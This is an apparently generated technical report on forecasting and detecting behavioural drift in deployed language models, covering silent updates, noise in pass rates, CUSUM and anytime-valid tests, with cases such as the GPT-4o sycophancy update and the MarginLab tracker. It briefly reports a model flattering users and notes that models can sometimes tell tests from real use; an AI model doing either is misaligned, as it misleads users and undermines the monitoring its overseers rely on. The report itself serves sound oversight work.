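# Forecasting Drift in a Deployed AI Model from One Monitored Metric

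## What is monitored and what counts as drift

A deployed AI system is one in working use, such as a chatbot on a bank's website, a coding assistant, or a program that sorts insurance claims. Whoever runs it (the operator) wants to know whether it still behaves as it did when it went live, but nobody can read every output. Many operators therefore track one number, computed at regular intervals from the system's behaviour, such as the share of test questions it answers correctly each morning. This number is the monitored signal, or metric. An operator can use the series of values to decide whether behaviour has already changed, estimate where it is heading, or look for signs of an abrupt shift before it begins.

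Most such systems now run on large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

### One name, many moving parts

The product that users call "the model" has several components. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training produces. Serving software runs the weights on chips and picks each token. A system prompt, which users normally do not see, gives standing instructions before every conversation. Tools such as web search supply material, filters block some requests and answers, and users decide what the system has to respond to. Any of these can change while the product keeps its name.

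A deployed model's weights change more often than its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. A further update in April 2025 made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, then restored the previous version. All three changes reached users within a week under the name "GPT-4o".

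Serving software can make a model's answers worse without any change to its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that began on 5 August, initially sending 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. In 2026 Anthropic traced complaints about its coding tool Claude Code to three changes, each affecting a different part of the traffic.

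A system prompt takes seconds to edit. According to a company statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), somebody at xAI made an unauthorised change to the prompt of its chatbot Grok at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025. For a few hours, Grok brought up ‘white genocide’ even when asked about baseball statistics.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) adds filters, retrieval, routing and the computing budget per answer to the list of things that can change. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own interface to the same models lacks. The computing budget matters because many models reason in writing before they answer, and operators shorten or disable that step to save money. For *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small model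 on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning switched off, the model's answers shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice increased, but they hardly changed with reasoning on.

A model's name is little help in tracking these changes. Abraham and Bucknall found that the identifier "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. They define a silent update as an undisclosed change that materially affects behaviour, but DeepSeek published release notes, so an attentive operator could have known about these releases. All nine providers in their sample offer dated or versioned identifiers, but only two publish a central list showing which version each general name currently points to, and none lets an outsider verify that the system responding is the one described in the safety report.

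A model's behaviour can change greatly while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares two tests of GPT-5. In August 2025 the model showed roughly ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones in long conversations, and in October the ratio was about the reverse. Different teams ran the two tests, which might explain part of the gap. But GPT-4o scored about the same in both, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain a complete reversal.

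### The number itself

Ordinary software monitoring counts crashes and error messages. A changed language model usually produces neither, since it still returns fluent text, and *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) accordingly recommends following properties of the outputs. These are the common choices:

| Monitored signal | One reading | A change it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Task pass rate | Share of test tasks with a correct result | Anything the tasks do not exercise |
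| Refusal rate | Share of requests the system declines | Worse answers to the requests it accepts |
| Grader's score | Average mark from a second model or a person | Faults the grader overlooks |
| Output length | Average number of tokens per answer | A wrong answer as long as the right one |
| Token probabilities | How likely the model rates particular next tokens | Changes outside the model, such as a new filter on its answers |
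| Distance between text embeddings | How far today's answers lie from baseline answers in meaning | A small change of wording with large consequences |

A text embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that a model computes to represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The baseline is the period or set of readings with which the operator compares later ones.

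Any rate nets out opposite movements. Suppose a system answers 200 test prompts before and after an update, and 12 prompts go from answered to refused while 12 others go the other way. The refusal rate has not moved at all. *RADE* (2026) proposes a statistic, $D$, that registers such swaps: the probability that a randomly drawn request gets a different type of outcome (answer, abstain or escalate, for instance) from the new version than from the old one. An operator can estimate it by counting:

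$$D \approx \frac{\text{test prompts whose outcome type changed}}{\text{all test prompts}}$$

In the example, $D$ is 24/200, or 0.12. As *RADE* warns, the statistic does not detect a change in an answer's content if the response is still an answer. When outcomes vary at random, $D$ is above zero even between two runs of the same version.

### Fixed prompts and live traffic

An operator can compute the metric on live traffic (whatever users send) or on a fixed prompt set, which is the same at every reading. This choice determines how the operator can interpret a change in the metric.

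A chatbot's overall refusal rate can change because users ask different questions, even if the chatbot stays the same. For example, if a chatbot refuses 2% of cooking questions and 20% of medical ones, its overall refusal rate is 3.8% when medical questions make up a tenth of the traffic and 7.4% when they make up three tenths. Such shifts happen in practice. OpenAI said in 2025 that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to an extent it had not seen a year earlier. A shift in users cannot change a metric measured on a fixed set of prompts.

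Fixed prompts become less representative as real use changes. A provider that knows the prompts can also tune its model to them, a risk Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge for their own proposals. Models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use, too. Kaplan checked for this with his own test-like questions and found no sign that it affected his results, though he could not rule it out. Live traffic avoids these problems but raises privacy concerns, and Anthropic's own controls on access to conversations slowed its engineers' search for the 2025 faults. *RADE* recommends pairing a persistent test set with a fresh one, which seems right, provided the operator keeps the two series of results separate.

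### Drift, exactly

The same prompt can produce many different answers, so behaviour is a matter of probabilities. A distribution lists the possible outcomes with the probability of each: 95% answered and 5% refused is a very simple one. Write $q_t(x)$ for the share of prompt $x$ among the inputs at time $t$, and $p_t(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the system responds to it with output $y$. The distribution of behaviour is then

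$$P_t(y) = \sum_x q_t(x)\, p_t(y \mid x).$$

Drift is a lasting change in $P_t$ relative to the baseline. "Lasting" has no natural threshold, so the operator has to choose one. A fault that clears within minutes is an incident rather than drift. Anthropic's routing error lasted about a month, which makes it drift under most reasonable thresholds.

The formula separates two sources of drift: changes in the inputs, which alter $q_t$, and changes in the system, at any layer from the weights to the filters, which alter $p_t(y \mid x)$. A fixed prompt set holds $q_t$ constant, so a lasting change in the metric on that set suggests that the system has changed.

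Another kind of change affects neither of the two terms. When a tax rate changes, the chatbot's old answer becomes wrong, although the chatbot still gives it. Machine-learning researchers call this concept drift, a change in the relation between an input and its correct output. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on monitoring, distinguishes it from feature drift (a change in the inputs) and prediction drift (a change in the outputs). Strictly, concept drift is not a drift in behaviour. It lowers a pass rate only if somebody updates the answer key, so the chatbot will still get full marks on a fixed prompt set with an old key.

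Changes can be sudden, like the edit to Grok's prompt, or gradual, like the shift among ChatGPT's users towards personal advice. They can also recur. A homework helper, for example, gets a different mix of questions in term time than in the holidays, so if its baseline covers only August, the return to term-time questions will look like drift every September.

Drift is not necessarily harmful. Leest and colleagues imagine a website where visits by younger users suddenly drop, setting off a drift alert. The alert would be the same whether the cause was an advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers (which calls for no action), a competitor's sale (which calls for retraining) or a broken data pipeline (which calls for repair).

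Papers define drift differently. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reserves "behavioral drift" for unintended changes that can break an application. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) uses "drift" for variation between repeated runs of one unchanged model, which is not drift under this report's definition.

That variation is considerable, though. At each step a language model computes probabilities for the possible next tokens, and the serving software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software should always take the most likely token. Nicholson repeatedly sent identical prompts to two small models. At temperature zero the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs was 0.24 for one model and 0.09 for the other; at 0.7 it was 0.99 for both. This is a single-author preprint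 that counts any difference in wording as a distinct answer, and its description of the set-up contains slips, so the exact fractions deserve little weight. Still, two readings of an unchanged system will differ. Kaplan asks what to make of a study in which the rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. Nobody can tell without knowing how much that rate would differ between two samples from the same model.

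### Detection, forecast and early warning

A series of readings is stationary if its statistical properties, such as average and spread, do not change over time, though individual readings still vary. Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. At a lag of one day, it is calculated by multiplying each reading's deviation from the average by the previous day's deviation, adding up the products, and dividing by the sum of all the squared deviations. A result near zero means that yesterday's deviation is little help in predicting today's, while a result near one means that high readings tend to follow high readings.

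Now take an invented operator who sends 1,000 fixed prompts a day. Over a baseline of 30 days the refusal rate averaged 5.0% and was stationary, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.3 percentage points. The last ten readings, in per cent, are

5.0, 5.5, 5.4, 5.1, 5.6, 6.1, 5.7, 5.9, 6.5, 6.2.

Detection means deciding that a change has already happened. Suppose the operator raises an alarm at any reading more than three standard deviations above the baseline average, a threshold of 5.9%. The sixth reading crosses it. If the rise began with the first of the ten readings, that day is the onset, and the detection delay, the time from onset to alarm, is five days. By the tenth day it is clear that the system refuses more than it did, but not why it does so or whether the rise will continue.

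A forecast is an estimate of future readings and their uncertainty. The best-fitting straight line through the ten readings rises 0.14 points a day and reaches 8.2% two weeks from now, with a 95% interval of about 6.9% to 9.6%. This interval accounts for the scatter of readings around the line but assumes the trend continues, so it excludes the chance that the provider reverses an update next Tuesday.

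An early warning is an alarm raised before a shift begins. Here the operator would want to know whether the refusal rate is about to jump to, say, 30%. A high current rate is poor evidence of that. According to the theory of critical slowing down, a system close to losing its stability recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its autocorrelation rises. After the operator subtracts the straight line, the ten readings have an autocorrelation of about −0.3 at a lag of one day. That is no sign of slow recovery, but ten readings are far too few to settle the question. The operator therefore has a firm detection, a conditional forecast and no early warning on the same day. If the provider swaps the model tonight, the readings may well show no sign of it beforehand.

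Early warning is based on the idea of a state, the set of all variables that together determine how a system evolves next. The number of variables is the state's dimension. A frictionless pendulum's state has dimension two, for its angle and its speed. A deployed chatbot's state would include the weights, the prompt, the filters, the server load and whatever its users are currently doing, and nobody knows its dimension. The metric reduces the whole state to one number, so very different states can give the same reading.

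A delay embedding is a vector of successive past readings of one signal, such as (5.9, 6.5, 6.2) from the series above, that stands in for the hidden state. It is unrelated to the embeddings that represent the meaning of texts.

### What official guidance asks

Very little is monitored so far. The main American document on monitoring is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a March 2026 report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and on 87 papers. It defines monitoring broadly, as any measurement of a system once it is at least partly in operation, and sorts it into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Tracking a pass rate falls under functionality.

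The report identifies detecting drift as a barrier, setting baselines and thresholds as a gap, and how often to take a reading as an open question. It imposes no duties itself, but refers readers to M-25-21, a White House budget office memorandum, for the continuous-monitoring requirements that apply to federal agencies. Its workshops and literature date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so it describes practice before most of the cases above.

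The EU's AI Act requires documentation and monitoring of general-purpose models after release, but Abraham and Bucknall object that its rules attach duties to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining those terms. They propose that providers update their documentation whenever a model's behaviour on a large set of prompts shifts past a calibrated threshold, measured, for instance, by the distribution of text embeddings. Their thresholds are illustrative, and they do not settle how to calibrate them.

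## Telling a real change from noise

Suppose an operator gives a coding assistant 50 programming tasks every day, and its baseline pass rate is 56%, or 28 tasks. Even if the assistant doesn't change, it will pass 25 tasks on some days and 32 on others, so a threshold for drift has to lie beyond that variation.

### What one day can show

The simplest model treats each task as the toss of a weighted coin that comes up "pass" with probability $p = 0.56$, regardless of the other tasks. The standard deviation of the pass rate over $n$ tasks is then

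$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{50}} \approx 0.070,$$

or 7.0 percentage points. About 95% of readings lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, which here means 13.8 points either way, from 42% to 70%.

A band this wide can hide a real drop. If the true pass rate fell to 53%, readings would land outside the band on about 7% of days, compared with 5% before the fall. Anthropic found a drop of that size, 3%, in one evaluation while investigating the 2026 complaints about Claude Code.

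To find such a fall, the operator has to pool many days. How many depends on the power of the test, meaning the probability that it detects a fall that has really happened. For a fall from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the usual standard is 80% power with a 5% risk of a false alarm, which requires

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2.$$

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm risk and the 0.84 sets the power. Detecting a fall from $p_0 = 0.56$ to $p_1 = 0.53$ takes roughly 2,150 tasks, or 43 days, all collected after the fall. Detecting a 10-point fall takes only 194 tasks, or four days.

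### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the operator knows the baseline exactly. Usually they have estimated it from $m$ earlier tasks, and the error in that estimate adds to the error in the later readings. The variance (squared standard deviation) of the difference is about $p(1-p)(1/n + 1/m)$. If the two periods are equally long, each needs about 4,320 tasks, or 86 days.

Later testing cannot make up for a short baseline. After 30 days (1,500 tasks), the baseline estimate has a standard deviation of 1.3 points. To detect a 3-point fall with 80% power, the difference between the baseline and later results must have a standard deviation of at most 1.1 points. The baseline alone exceeds that limit, so power stays below 80% however long the operator keeps testing.

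Repeating the same 50 tasks every day also reduces day-to-day noise, because some tasks pass nearly every time and others nearly always fail. *Terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, a LessWrong analysis of coding agents' scores, puts the correlation $\rho$ between repeated attempts at one task at 0.5 to 0.8. The day-to-day standard deviation on a fixed set of tasks is $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so the 95% band narrows from 13.8 points to between 6 and 10, and the operator can detect a change on these 50 tasks sooner.

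The same repetition is a drawback if the operator wants to know how well the assistant codes in general. With $\rho = 0.5$, 1,500 runs spread over 50 tasks contain about as much information as 97 runs of different tasks, so the margin of error is about 10 points, not the 2.5 that the simple formula gives. The effect was milder in the LessWrong analysis, where treating all 52,104 trials as independent halved the width of the confidence intervals.

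Different tasks can also fail together. Basedash's *Our AI benchmark couldn't detect a 7 point regression* describes a company benchmark in which several questions drew on the same revenue table, so a model that misread the table failed four at once. If all 50 tasks came in groups of four that always passed or failed together, the daily band would double to about 28 points. Basedash computes the change for each question separately, which removes differences in difficulty, and then bootstraps, redrawing the data at random many times to see how much the average moves. The bootstrap has to redraw whole groups of related questions, or the interval will still be too narrow.

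Neighbouring days may also be correlated (autocorrelation), for example because the servers are busy all week. If the correlation between one day and the next is $\phi$ and fades geometrically after that, the variance of a long average is $(1+\phi)/(1-\phi)$ times what it would be if the days were independent. At $\phi = 0.3$ the factor is 1.86, so the 43 days become 80.

### MarginLab's tracker

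MarginLab, which describes itself as independent of the model providers, publicly runs a tracker with almost exactly this design. Every day it gives Claude Code 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering problems. MarginLab cites Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem as its motive on the tracker's page, as quoted by qwesr123 in *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. It always runs the latest release of Claude Code with the best current model, so the results track the product customers get, and a change in the results could come from the model or the software around it.

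In late January 2026, the tracker showed a statistically significant fall of about 4 percentage points over the previous month. Second-hand accounts give a baseline pass rate of 58% and a recent rate of 54% over 655 runs. The fall drew hundreds of comments on the programmers' forum Hacker News.

Whether that fall is significant depends on whether the baseline is exact or estimated. If it is exactly 58%, the standard deviation over 655 runs is 1.93 points, so a 4-point fall is 2.07 standard deviations. A change at least that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, which just meets the 5% standard. If the baseline is an estimate from another 655 runs, the standard deviation of the difference is 2.74 points. The fall is then only 1.46 standard deviations and is not significant, because chance would produce a change at least that large about 14% of the time.

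For a 4-point fall to be significant, the baseline would need around 6,000 runs, or four months of testing. The tracker's chart began on 8 January. Even with a baseline that large, rounding could change the result, because 58 and 54 are rounded figures and a true fall of 3.7 points would not be significant.

MarginLab's published method, quoted in the thread on frontpage, models tests as coin tosses and computes "95% confidence intervals around daily, weekly, and monthly pass rates". One commenter read this as counting the uncertainty of only one of the two measurements being compared, and argued that the interval should be for the difference between them. If that reading is right, so is the objection. The thresholds published later don't settle whether it is. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists them as 13.8 percentage points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. At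 a 56% pass rate, the coin-toss formula gives 13.8, 5.2 and 2.6 even with a perfectly known baseline, so the thresholds for 350 and 1,400 runs look too low.

There was a real fault at about that time. An Anthropic engineer replied in the thread that the company had introduced it in Claude Code's harness (the program that runs the model and its tools) on 26 January and rolled it back on the 28th. This is weak support for the tracker's alarm. A 4-point fall over 655 task runs is 26 extra failures. The fault can have affected at most three days of testing, or 150 tasks, so it could explain the whole fall only if it lowered the pass rate by 17 points on those days. A drop that large would have been visible in the daily readings without any monthly average.

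In the same thread, a co-author of the original SWE-bench benchmark advised MarginLab to use 300 tasks and run them five or ten times a day. Those 1,500 to 3,000 daily runs would be enough, by the simple formula, to detect a 3-point drop in a day or two. He also said that overloaded servers can change the score. Other commenters replied that users experience overloaded servers too, so a tracker should count them. They are right if the metric is meant to describe the service, but an operator who wants to know whether the weights have changed needs to separate the effect of server load from the effect of the weights.

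A smaller project, LiveNerf, handles the baseline better. It began testing Anthropic's Opus 5.5 about two and a half days after the model's launch, as NinjaHawk (2026) reports in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*. NinjaHawk screened 2,336 questions by asking each four times. The model got about 97% of them always right or always wrong, and such questions are little use for detecting small changes. He kept 78 of the others and has asked them every day since, through a fixed version of Claude Code.

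The first ten days gave a baseline of 58.4%. The next ten days were 0.7 points above it and the ten after that were 1.5 points below, each difference having a standard error (the standard deviation of an estimate) of 1.8 points. Neither difference met the threshold that NinjaHawk had registered in advance. The standard error includes the baseline's uncertainty but is still smaller than the 2.5 points the coin-toss formula would give. This is probably because the same questions were repeated, since a correlation of about 0.5 between periods would produce the smaller figure.

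"No detectable degradation" describes this result fairly, but with a standard error of 1.8 points, the panel has at least an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the change is about 5 points or larger. The 95% interval for the last ten days runs from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 2. A 5-point change on questions the model half knows may be a very small change overall, because those questions make up only 3% of the pool. Because the panel concentrates on those questions, it is poor at detecting a rare fault that makes the model miss one easy question in a hundred.

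### Why testing every day misleads

A 5% risk of a false alarm applies to one test. An operator who tests every day at that level should expect $365 \times 0.05 \approx 18$ false alarms a year. Over 30 independent days, the probability of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79.$$

MarginLab adds weekly and monthly tests to the daily one, which gives chance still more opportunities.

In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown reports a pass rate of about 52% on the latest day against a baseline of 65%, calls the difference significant at the 5% level and concludes that there is a real decline. That conclusion does not follow, because an unchanged system would produce about five days that extreme in 95 days of testing. If he used 50 tasks a day, as MarginLab does, 52% is inside the band, whose lower edge is 51.8%. Brown, who sells access to competing models, also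 gives his readers the sound advice not to trust a single bad day.

A stricter daily limit would reduce false alarms but slow detection. To get one false alarm a year, the operator would alert only on readings below about 36.5%. A fall to 46% would then take 11 days to detect on average, and a fall to 53% would take roughly 100. Detection is slow because the rule judges each day's reading separately, so a run of twenty slightly poor readings counts for no more than one.

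### Adding up the evidence

Sequential methods carry evidence forward from one reading to the next. The classic one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It compares two hypotheses, in this case that the pass rate is still 56% and that it has fallen to 53%. After each task the operator computes how much more probable the result is under the second hypothesis than under the first, takes the logarithm and adds it to a running total that cannot go below zero:

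$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}\right), \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

Here $x_t$ is the result of task $t$. A pass adds $\ln(0.53/0.56) = -0.055$ to the sum and a failure adds $\ln(0.47/0.44) = +0.066$. Without the floor at zero, a long good spell would push the sum far below zero, and a later fall in the pass rate wouldn't show until the sum had climbed back up.

With one reading a day, the calculation becomes simple enough for a spreadsheet. The operator takes the point halfway between the two hypotheses, 54.5%, and adds up the shortfalls below it:

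$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + 54.5 - y_t),$$

where $y_t$ is the day's pass rate in per cent. Suppose the alarm threshold is 52 points and the readings are these:

| Day | Pass rate (%) | 54.5 minus reading | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 52 | +2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 60 | −5.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 46 | +8.5 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 50 | +4.5 | 13.0 |
| 6 | 54 | +0.5 | 13.5 |
| 7 | 44 | +10.5 | 24.0 |
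| 8 | 48 | +6.5 | 30.5 |
| 9 | 44 | +10.5 | 41.0 |
| 10 | 46 | +8.5 | 49.5 |
| 11 | 50 | +4.5 | 54.0 (alarm) |

Every reading stays within the one-day band of 42% to 70%, so a daily test would have found nothing. The CUSUM raises an alarm on day 11. Its total was last at zero on day 3, so the fall probably began on day 4, which would make the detection delay seven days.

The threshold of 52 determines how often this CUSUM gives a false alarm. Its average run length, the mean time to a false alarm when nothing has changed, is about a year. The probability of a false alarm within the first 30 days is about 4%, partly because the total starts at zero and takes time to climb. Daily tests at the 5% level have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm over the same period. A lower threshold would shorten both the average run length and the detection delay.

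The operator also has to decide which fall to look for. The following delays, which come from a standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, all assume one false alarm a year:

| Rule | Average delay, 3-point fall | Average delay, 10-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM tuned to 3 points (reference 54.5%, threshold 52) | 29 days | 7 days |
| CUSUM tuned to 10 points (reference 51%, threshold 21) | 45 days | 5 days |
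| Alarm on any single day below 36.5% | about 100 days | 11 days |

Tuning for the small fall seems better here, because it detects a large fall two days later but a small one sixteen days sooner.

CUSUM is just as sensitive to the baseline as the simpler tests. Suppose the operator estimated 56% from 1,500 tasks and the true rate is one standard deviation lower, at 54.7%. False alarms will then come about every 87 days instead of once a year. If the true rate is one standard deviation higher, false alarms become very rare, but a 3-point fall takes 61 days to detect. When an operator raises the threshold because of frequent false alarms, the actual cause may be a baseline estimate that is too high.

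### The limit on speed

There is a limit to how quickly any method can detect a change for a given rate of false alarms. It depends on how different the behaviour is before and after, and the measure of that difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For pass rates it is

$$D(p_1 \| p_0) = p_1 \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}.$$

The divergence is the average amount that one task adds to the CUSUM's logarithms after the fall, ignoring the floor at zero. A fall from 56% to 53% gives 0.00182 per task, and a fall from 56% to 46% gives 0.0201, eleven times as much. For small falls, the divergence grows with the square of the fall, so a fall half as large gives about a quarter as much evidence per task.

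In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proved that, as the average run length $\gamma$ grows very large, the worst-case average delay of any method is at least about

$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D(p_1 \| p_0)}.$$

One false alarm a year at 50 tasks a day means $\gamma = 18{,}250$ tasks, whose natural logarithm is 9.81. Dividing 9.81 by each divergence gives 5,395 tasks (about 108 days) for the 3-point fall and 488 tasks (about 10 days) for the 10-point fall.

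Those figures should not go into an operator's plan as they stand, because CUSUM takes only 29 and 5 days in the same conditions. These shorter delays are consistent with the bound, since Lorden's expression is only the leading term for very long run lengths, and a year is not long enough when each task carries so little evidence. After about 550 tasks, or 11 days, earlier results have almost no effect on the CUSUM. A year therefore contains only some 33 separate opportunities for a false alarm, rather than one for each of its 18,250 tasks, and a much lower threshold is enough. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM has the shortest possible delay by Lorden's worst-case measure, provided both pass rates are known and the tasks are independent.

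So with 50 independent pass-or-fail results a day, no formula will detect the 3-point fall in much less than 29 days. Increasing this to 1,500 independent results a day, still with one false alarm a year, would let CUSUM detect the fall in a little over two days.

### Methods that assume less

CUSUM requires the baseline and the size of the fall to be specified in advance. Several later methods relax one or both requirements, but each has a drawback as a result.

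| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Known baseline, chosen size of fall, independent results | Shortest worst-case delay for its run length | A small error in the baseline changes the false-alarm rate severalfold |
| Page–Hinkley | A stable stretch long enough to supply an average | Nothing until the operator calibrates it on past data | The average follows a slow decline |
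| ADWIN | Independent values between fixed limits | A limit on the false-alarm probability at each step | Slow to find small changes |
| Bayesian online change-point detection | A model of the readings and of how often changes come | Correct probabilities if the model is right | No limit on false alarms if the model is wrong |
| Anytime-valid tests | A null hypothesis that holds at each step, given the past | A limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm | Slow after a long stable period unless restarted |

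The Page–Hinkley test is a CUSUM that replaces the fixed baseline with the average of all readings so far. It adds up how far each reading falls below that average, minus a small tolerance, and raises an alarm when the total has risen far enough above its lowest point. This suits an operator who has no baseline. But when the pass rate declines steadily from the first day, the average falls half as fast, so the gap between each reading and the average is only half the actual decline.

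ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", is the work of Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà (2007). It keeps a window of recent results and tries every way of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than chance allows, it drops the older part and reports a change. In the simplest version, parts of length $n_0$ and $n_1$ have to differ by more than

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}},$$

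where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of a false alarm at each step. The user does not have to specify a baseline or a size of fall. The price is caution. After a stable year of 50 tasks a day, with $\delta = 0.05$, a 10-point fall reaches this threshold after about 15 days and a 3-point fall after about 300. ADWIN makes sense for a stream of thousands of results an hour, but not for 50 expensive tasks a day.

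Bayesian online change-point detection, which Ryan Adams and David MacKay described in 2007, gives the probability of a change instead of the alarm that the other methods give. Each new reading either continues the current regime or starts a new one. The algorithm estimates how long the current regime has lasted by weighing every possible duration by how well it predicted the reading. The user supplies the hazard, the probability of a change on any given day.

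The hazard strongly affects how soon a drop in the pass rate triggers an alarm. Suppose changes come once a year on average, the old pass rate is exactly 56%, and any pass rate is equally likely after a change. A reading of 36%, 20 points below the baseline, is about 9.5 times as probable under a new regime as under the old one. But the prior odds were 1 to 364, so the probability that a new regime began that day is only about 2.5%. A few more days of similar readings would be enough to conclude that a change had occurred. An operator who expects a silent update every month should set a higher hazard, which will produce earlier alarms but also more false ones.

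### Tests that survive constant checking

Anytime-valid tests keep their guarantee however often the operator looks at the results and whenever they stop. These tests are usually explained as a bet. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that tasks will fail, at odds that would be fair if the pass rate were still 56%. Each pass multiplies the gambler's money by $0.53/0.56 = 0.946$, and each failure multiplies it by $0.47/0.44 = 1.068$. If the rate is still 56%, the gambler gains nothing on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. An operator who raises an alarm at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the system's whole life.

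The gambler's money is an example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, no matter when monitoring stops. A confidence sequence applies the same idea to estimates. It gives an interval at each moment, and all of the intervals contain the true value with a stated probability. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. After 1,500 tasks, a standard construction gives at best about 3.9 points either way, compared with 2.5 for an interval that is valid only at that moment.

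The gambler detects drift more slowly after a stable period because he loses money while the system is stable. If the pass rate is 53% from the first day, he reaches 20 units after about 33 days. If the system is stable for a year and then falls to 53%, he has lost nearly everything by then and needs about 400 more days to recover. Jaehyeok Shin, Aaditya Ramdas and Alessandro Rinaldo developed e-detectors, which solve this by starting a new bet at every step and combining the bets. E-detectors guarantee a minimum average time until a false alarm, called the average run length, but no longer limit the chance of a false alarm over the system's lifetime. This guarantee is usually more useful for continuous monitoring, since almost any system will change eventually. Behavioural shift auditing, a way of comparing two versions of a model, also uses anytime-valid tests.

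Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas applied confidence sequences to deployed models in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2022). They argue that most drift alarms test for the wrong thing, because many changes in the inputs do no harm. Their method raises an alarm only if the lowest plausible error rate in deployment exceeds the highest plausible error rate on the original data by more than a tolerance the operator chooses. With a tolerance of 5 points, the method would by design ignore the 3-point fall in the 50-task example.

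### When nobody knows the right answer

All of this assumes that each result can be marked right or wrong. For coding tasks, a test program does this within minutes. On live traffic, the correct answer may arrive weeks later or never.

One way around this is to compare the inputs, or the model's internal representations of them, with those from the baseline period. An operator can measure the distance between the two sets, or test whether a second program can learn to tell them apart. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which such detectors silently missed some shifts and overreacted to others. This is to be expected, because the detectors have no data on the model's errors and so can't distinguish the shifts that cause errors from those that don't.

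In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Salim Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict where the first will make mistakes, then apply Podkopaev and Ramdas's approach to the predicted errors, so that monitoring doesn't require labels. They report good detection and few false alarms under several kinds of shift. The method's weakness is that the error predictor learned from old mistakes. If a silent update makes a chatbot wrong in a new way but leaves its wording as fluent as before, the predictor may well miss the new errors.

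Lamaakal and colleagues use unlabelled signals only to decide when to collect more labels. Their system monitors the distance between representations and the model's average uncertainty. When these rise, people label more examples drawn at random from recent traffic. The system uses those labels to compute an upper limit on the current error rate that stays valid under repeated checking. If the limit exceeds a threshold, the system stops answering or hands cases to a person, and prepares to retrain the model or restore an earlier version.

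The paper reports almost no unsafe operation with moderate labeling effort on two image collections and one synthetic stream, so how well the method works for language models is an open question. The guarantee depends on random sampling, so the limit is invalid if staff label only the cases that users complain about. The method also needs many labels. With 50 labels, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for such averages, puts the upper limit on the error rate 17 percentage points above the observed rate, even for a single check. Narrowing that gap to 5 points takes about 600 labels, and keeping the limit valid under repeated checks takes more.

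## Metrics designed to reveal a changed model

A pass rate records only whether each answer is right or wrong, so the operator with 50 coding tasks a day needs about a month to notice a 3-point fall. It discards information such as the wording of the answer and, on some services, the probabilities from which the software drew each token. Metrics that use this information can reveal a changed model within a day or so, and some cost less than a dollar a year. None of them detects every change, so the operator's choice of metric determines which kinds of drift will go unnoticed.

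Access to the model limits which metrics can be used. Most customers use an API, which lets their programs send prompts and receive text. Some APIs also return probabilities. Only someone who runs the weights can read the model's internal vectors.

### Comparing whole answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests for a suspected change by comparing two samples of text. The customer sends the same prompts to a reference and to an endpoint (one provider's address for one model), collects several answers to each prompt, and tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. The reference can be a copy of the published weights or, to look for drift, the same endpoint's answers from last month.

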